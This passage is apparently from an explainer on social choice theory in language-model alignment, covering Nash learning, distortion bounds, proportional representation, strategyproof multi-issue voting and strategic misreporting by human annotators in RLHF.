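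This is a game between two players with opposite interests, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that this equilibrium is also a maximal lottery over all texts up to a given length. Nobody can list all those texts, so in practice developers train the model against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

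Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, except that they share the original's probability, but near-copies can have a larger effect. For example, if a paraphrase of response b is one word shorter and everyone slightly prefers it, the paraphrase beats b by a margin of 1 and can take all of b's probability.

### How much satisfaction can comparisons hide?

Comparisons show which response people prefer, but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose because this information is missing. It assumes that each annotator's utility for a response is between 0 and 1, and that they choose the response with higher utility with probability σ(η × the difference in utility). A large η means that even small differences usually decide the choice. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve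 divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

Without the penalty for drifting, the worst case for standard training is at least about η when η is large, and at most proportional to η². For Nash learning, it is at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee better. With η = 10, Nash learning would achieve at least roughly a fifth of the best possible average utility, while standard training might achieve only a tenth or less.

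An example shows where the limit of η/2 comes from. Take η = 10, one special response and a large number of ordinary ones:

- 32 per cent of annotators give the special response a utility of 1 and the others 0.
- 68 per cent give the special response 0 and the others 0.1.

The first group almost always prefers the special response. The second group prefers it to an ordinary one with probability 1 − σ(1), or 27 per cent. The special response therefore wins 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.27 of its comparisons, which is about half. The ordinary responses also tie with each other, so no method can pick out the special response from these comparisons, although its average utility is 0.32 and theirs is 0.07. The ratio is about 4.6, and it approaches η/2 = 5 as the second group's preferences get weaker.

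These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't show that Nash learning would satisfy people more in practice. With the penalty for drifting from the original model, Nash learning's guarantee still holds compared with policies that drift no further. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how well standard training does when the compared responses come from the original model, as they often do. It also considers only average utility, which can be high even if a minority gets nothing.

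### Giving each group its share

Standard training and Nash learning can both produce a model that never gives the response a minority prefers. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one of two responses, both methods train the model to choose it every time, unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. If two per cent of the annotators change sides, the result flips. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that each response's probability should instead reflect the share of people who like it best.

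The obvious way to do this is to pick an annotator at random and give their favourite response, but this requires knowing everyone's favourite. We can't always work out the favourites from pairwise shares, as we saw with two voters who have opposite rankings.

The comparison results still limit how many people can have each response as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite is x prefers x to every other response, so x can't be the favourite of more people than prefer it in its worst comparison. In the five-voter election, these limits are 60 per cent for a, 40 per cent for b and zero for c. They add up to 100 per cent, so they must be the true shares of favourites. In the cycle with 20 annotators, the limits are 35, 45 and 40 per cent, which leaves several possibilities. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are possible and choose a policy close to them. Their method guarantees each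 response at least a certain fraction of its supporters' share, and that fraction depends on the profile. A setting lets developers move gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

The methods give very different results for the five-voter election. For standard training, the table assumes that the original model was equally likely to give each response. The other two rows assume no penalty for drifting:

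| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards, β = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Bradley–Terry rewards, β = 10 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional to first choices | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Proportional shares depend only on first choices, so they don't reflect the fact that nobody ranks b last. They also don't help a person who asks one question and gets a response they dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that address this problem by training several reward models for different groups, showing users a range of responses, or adapting to each user. Proportionality is also a bad goal when some preferences are mistakes. If 10 per cent of annotators prefer a response with a wrong drug dose, the model shouldn't give that response to one patient in ten.

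### What a second comparison reveals

If annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. But suppose each person makes the choice twice, perhaps with slightly different wording so that they don't just repeat their first answer. Indifferent people will give the same answer only half the time, while people with strong preferences almost always will.

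This would also help in the example with the special response. If everyone were indifferent, 25 per cent would choose it twice. The actual figure would be about 37 per cent, showing that some people like it a lot.

Halpern and colleagues describe two theoretical studies that make this idea precise. Under mild conditions on the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how common each kind of preference is in the population. Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but the product of the two groups' utilities is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a developer who cares about equality could choose the first. This method requires developers to record which comparisons came from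 the same person.

### Is disagreement noise or conflict?

The Bradley–Terry model has a natural justification if each response has a true quality that annotators sometimes misjudge. Their disagreements are then errors, like those of the friends guessing which restaurant is nearest. Ge and colleagues object that annotators often disagree because they have different values. In that case, developers have to choose a voting rule on its merits.

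The comparisons often don't show whether people's choices vary at random or their preferences differ. A 60 to 40 split could come from identical people who each choose one response 60 per cent of the time, or from two groups with fixed opinions. Cycles don't distinguish the two either, because random errors can also produce them. A better test is whether people disagree with themselves as often as they disagree with others, which requires several comparisons from each person.

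Some evidence points to real conflict. Halpern and colleagues cite studies in which people's views of good behaviour by AI systems differ by background and culture. In the abortion study by Fish and colleagues, a language model could usually predict from two people's other answers which of them would rate a statement higher. If the differences had been noise, it would have been right only about half the time. But abortion is unusually divisive, and Halpern and colleagues note that standard training has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree. Whether a program runs correctly does not depend on anyone's values, though how much its author should explain may.

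Developers can also give annotators written principles to follow, which lets them treat some disagreements as errors. An annotator who prefers a charming but false answer, for example, has then misapplied the principles. But someone still has to choose the principles and decide what to do when they conflict, so the disagreement remains.

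## Can voters gain by misreporting when outcomes have many parts?

Voting rules can use only the preferences that people report, and people sometimes gain by misreporting them. Suppose three friends rank the four dinners and choose by Borda's rule:

| | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends 1 and 2 | fish, white | fish, red | meat, red | meat, white |
| Friend 3 | fish, red | fish, white | meat, red | meat, white |

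Fish with white beats fish with red by 8 points to 7. But if friend 3 dishonestly ranks fish with white last, it gets only 6 points, and friend 3's favourite wins.

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters can have any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, every strategyproof rule that picks a single winner is a dictatorship. Two yes-or-no issues produce four outcomes, so the theorem applies to them unless something limits the preferences that voters can have.

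Single-peaked preferences are limited enough that voters can't gain by misreporting when the group chooses the median. Suppose five friends want to spend 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros on dinner and choose the median, 30. The friend who wants to spend 50 gains nothing by asking for 500, because the median would stay at 30. Asking for less than 30 would only lower it.

### Separate votes leave nothing to gain

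Separable preferences are also limited enough to prevent gains from misreporting, at least for yes-or-no issues. Suppose a town votes on a park and a library, and a resident wants the park whether or not the town builds the library. The resident's vote on the park affects only the park. If the rule is monotone, voting no can stop the park but can't help it pass, so an honest vote is always at least as good. The same is true of the library, so lying on both issues at once doesn't help either.

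Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that a strategyproof rule must decide each yes-or-no issue by its own monotone vote, provided that voters can have any separable preferences and every combination of decisions can win. The threshold can differ between issues, so the town could require a simple majority for the park and two thirds for the library.

According to Lang and Xia, Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen extended this result in 1999 to issues with more values. If the voters' separable preferences are varied enough, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it decides each issue separately by a strategyproof rule. But if there are three wines and the friends may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the wine vote. If that vote is strategyproof, either one friend chooses the wine or at least one wine can never win.

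These rules decide issues separately, so by Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem, all of them except dictatorships sometimes choose a Pareto-dominated outcome when there are three or more issues. In the example by Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 110 wins although all three voters prefer 001. The rule is strategyproof, so no voter can gain by lying alone, but if any two of them vote for 001, all three are better off.

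### Giving up the pool to get the court

Sequential voting lets people take earlier results into account, which also gives them a reason to influence those results. The three-voter profile that introduced sequential voting shows how. Here it is as a vote on a swimming pool, followed by a vote on a tennis court:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | both | court only | pool only | neither |
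| Voter 2 | pool only | both | court only | neither |
| Voter 3 | court only | neither | pool only | both |

As before, honest voting gives voter 1 their third choice, which is now "pool only". But if voter 1 votes against the pool, the pool fails, everyone then supports the court, and voter 1 gets their second choice.

Voter 1 has separable preferences and always wants a pool. The lie works because the result on the pool changes how voters 2 and 3 vote on the court. In simultaneous voting, a ballot on one issue can't affect the others in this way.

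Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2010 that the town could prevent this only by using a dictatorship. If voters can have any O-legal preferences and every outcome can win, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules, even for two yes-or-no issues. In that case, only four O-legal rankings aren't separable, but allowing them is enough to rule out all other strategyproof rules.

Xia and Conitzer also found that sequential voting can be strategyproof when all voters have lexicographic preferences with the same order of importance and the group votes on the issues in that order. The group must decide each issue by a strategyproof rule, but that rule may depend on earlier results. For example, the friends could choose between red and white wine by majority if they are having fish, but let one friend choose if they are having meat. A lexicographic voter cares more about the current issue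 than about all later ones combined, so they can't gain by sacrificing it to influence the rest. Voter 1, by contrast, prefers "court only" to "pool only" and is willing to give up the pool to get the court.

### When everyone reasons ahead

So far, only voter 1 has lied. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, studied what happens when all voters know each other's preferences and think ahead. In the town, they can work backwards from the vote on the court:

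- If the pool passes, the remaining choice is between "both" and "pool only". Voters 2 and 3 prefer "pool only", so it wins.
- If the pool fails, the remaining choice is between "court only" and "neither". Everyone prefers "court only".

The vote on the pool is therefore a choice between "pool only" and "court only". Voters 1 and 3 prefer "court only", so they vote against the pool, and the town builds only the court.

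If the town votes on the court first, the same reasoning produces the opposite result. Voters 1 and 2 will approve the pool whether or not the court passes, so the first vote is a choice between "both" and "pool only". Voters 2 and 3 prefer "pool only", so they vote against the court, even though "court only" is voter 3's favourite outcome. The chair can still determine the result by choosing the order.

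With this kind of reasoning, every vote comes down to a majority choice between two outcomes, so a Condorcet winner always wins. If there is none, the result can be terrible. Xia and colleagues proved that for p yes-or-no issues and at least 2p² + 1 voters, there is a profile in which every voter ranks the winner among their last

⌊p/2 + 2⌋

outcomes, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the same profile, all voters prefer 2^p − p(p + 1)/2 other outcomes to the winner. With ten issues and 201 voters, the winner can thus be among everyone's last 7 of 1,024 outcomes, and there can be 969 outcomes that everyone prefers. Honest voters with separable preferences never do this badly, since at least one of them ranks 63 or more outcomes below the winner.

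The result can't be worse than this bound. With ten issues, the winner must beat ten different outcomes in head-to-head votes. More than half of the voters prefer the winner in each vote, so the average voter prefers it in more than five. At least one voter therefore prefers it in six or more, and ranks at least six outcomes below it.

Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues found profiles in which every order produces a winner that all voters rank near the bottom. Similar failures occur when all preferences are O-legal, but separable or lexicographic preferences prevent some of them. Earlier researchers had partly attributed the bad results of multi-issue voting to voters not knowing each other's preferences. These examples show that full information doesn't solve the problem, although it is unrealistic to assume that voters know each other's rankings of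 1,024 outcomes.

### Treating a model's questions as issues

Annotators who compare responses for a language model can also misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows when annotators have no reason to do so. It treats each question a deployed model receives as an issue.

On each question z, the model chooses between two options. Let α_z be the list of differences between the options' features, such as how much more accurate and how much shorter the first one is. A person n has a weight for each feature, and θₙ is the list of these weights. The person values the first option more than the second by α_z · θₙ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The model has its own weights θ and chooses the first option with probability σ(α_z · θ), as in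 the Bradley–Terry model. Compared with a model that tosses a coin, it gives person n a welfare of

Uₙ(θ) = the average over all questions of (α_z · θₙ) × (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2).

The person's weights are the same for every question, so we can take them out of the average:

Uₙ(θ) = θₙ · ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = the average of α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2).

The model's impact vector, ψ(θ), measures how much more of each feature people get from the model than from coin tosses.

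Suppose a model faces two questions equally often. On the first, one option is a point more accurate than the other and equally brief, and the model chooses it 90 per cent of the time. On the second, one option is a point less accurate but two points briefer, and the model chooses it 30 per cent of the time. Compared with coin tosses, the model's impact on accuracy is (1 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2))/2 = 0.3, and its impact on brevity is (0 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.2))/2 = −0.2. Someone who cares equally about both therefore gains 0.1, but someone who cares twice as much about brevity loses 0.1.

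A person's welfare is an average over questions, so how they want the model to answer one question doesn't depend on its other answers. These separable preferences let the group safely vote on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues count each person's report only as a vote for one side, and use a monotone rule to turn the votes into the probability of choosing each option. They prove that all such rules are strategyproof, for the same reason as in the vote on the park and the library. A single model may not be able to match the result on every question, but it can match the overall impact vector, or come as close as we like, and so give each person the same welfare as those results would.

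### Training as a random dictatorship

One of these rules is a random dictatorship, which draws a person at random for each question and chooses the option they prefer. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons can have the same impact. When developers fit a linear reward model, the best fit satisfies

the average of α_z × (μ_z − σ(α_z · θ)) = 0,

where μ_z is the share of labels that favour the first option. If the model faces the same mix of questions after training, its impact vector is therefore the average of α_z × (μ_z − 1/2). Asking a randomly chosen annotator each question would have exactly this impact. If the labels are noiseless, meaning that annotators always choose the option they prefer, each μ_z is a share of votes. The trained model then gives everyone the same welfare as a strategyproof rule.

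Unrestricted rewards follow Borda's rule, which friend 3 could manipulate, but whether friend 3's trick works depends on how the model uses the rewards. It fails here because the model chooses between two given options with the fitted probabilities, but it would work again if developers trained the model to always give the response with the highest reward.

Drawing a different person for each issue is also risky when the issues depend on each other. If the friends draw one person to choose the main course and another to choose the wine, Anna's white wine could end up with someone else's meat, the dinner she likes least. *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains* proves that all rules of this kind are strategyproof exactly when preferences are top-separable. Preferences are top-separable when each voter prefers their favourite value of an issue to its other values, however the group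 settles the other issues.

### What honesty costs

A random dictatorship ignores how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Suppose one of ten people values a yes over a no by 2 points, while each of the others values a no over a yes by 0.1. A yes is better for the group by 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 points, but the random dictatorship chooses it only one time in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare.

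They also estimated the loss from four sets of human choices. The last two columns show how well two versions of the model predicted choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting:

| Choices | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% | 89.1% |
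| Which language-model response is better | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% | 58.6% |

A margin of 0.66 means that the average question splits people 83 to 17. The more people agree, the less a random dictatorship loses. The language-model data come from 2,387 annotators, and the food data from only 19 people. A random dictatorship, ordinary training and even the model with the highest total welfare would each leave some of the annotators worse off than coin tosses would. Developers can set a minimum welfare for everyone, but this lowers the average.

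These calculations assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The features can be complicated, so Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squared features changed the results. Adding them clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data. On all four datasets, a model built for linear utilities lost at most 4 per cent of the best possible welfare when the true utilities included squared terms.

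This test is reassuring only where the models predict people's choices well. For the trolley problems, the linear model's log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005. This is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50 per cent, so the welfare estimates for that dataset mean little.

The guarantee also depends on linearity. If a group voted on every question and followed each result exactly, no voter whose utilities add up across questions could gain by lying. But a trained model matches only the overall impact on the features it uses. If people care about something else, such as tone, they may be better off under one model than another with the same impact vector, and an annotator could gain by lying.

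The questions may also affect each other. In the food data, one feature is a recipient's last donation, so each decision changes later comparisons. People may then have a reason to sacrifice one decision for the next, as voter 1 did with the pool.

### Annotators who exaggerate

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, also with linear utilities. They study methods that estimate each annotator's weights and choose the policy with the highest total utility. Suppose annotator 1 cares only about accuracy and annotator 2 only about brevity:

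| | Accuracy | Brevity | Total utility if honest | Total if annotator 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Response b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both annotators are honest, response a wins. But if annotator 1 labels the comparisons as though they disliked brevity as much as they like accuracy, response b wins, and annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

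Annotator 1 prefers b in any case, so the lie changes only how strong that preference seems. It would not change the result under a rule that counts only which side each person takes. This is one reason the two papers reach different conclusions. Methods that measure how much people care can choose better compromises, but they also let people gain by exaggerating.

Even in ordinary training, noisy labels show how strong a preference is. An annotator who slightly prefers one response might choose it 60 per cent of the time, but can gain influence by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy, annotators always gain by exaggerating how strong their preferences are. If they all exaggerate as much as they can, the labels are no longer noisy and the result is again a random dictatorship.

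The papers also differ in the number of options. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider many questions with two options each, which makes preferences separable. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow a single question to have many possible responses, which annotators can rank in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. They use it to prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total utility. Suppose one annotator gives response A a utility of 1 and response B almost 1, while everyone else gives A 0 and B 1. If the first annotator is a dictator, A is chosen for a total of 1, although B has a total of almost k. The bound also applies to methods that use lotteries. Choosing between two patients is more like the two-option setting, while a chatbot has a huge number of possible responses to each prompt.

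To get around their own theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can vary each feature independently. They then estimate every annotator's weights and use the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. If the estimates are exact, only the sign of each median matters, so the majority decides each feature as a yes-or-no issue and the method is strategyproof. But the independence assumption fails if, for example, more accurate responses have to be longer.

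With noisy labels, annotators can still gain a little by lying. For d features and n comparisons per annotator, the possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the policies the model could follow.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method approaches the best possible total utility with enough annotators and enough comparisons from each. This holds only if the median weight is close to the average. When a few people care a lot and the rest care slightly in the other direction, as in the example with ten people, the median and the average can have opposite signs, however many annotators there are.
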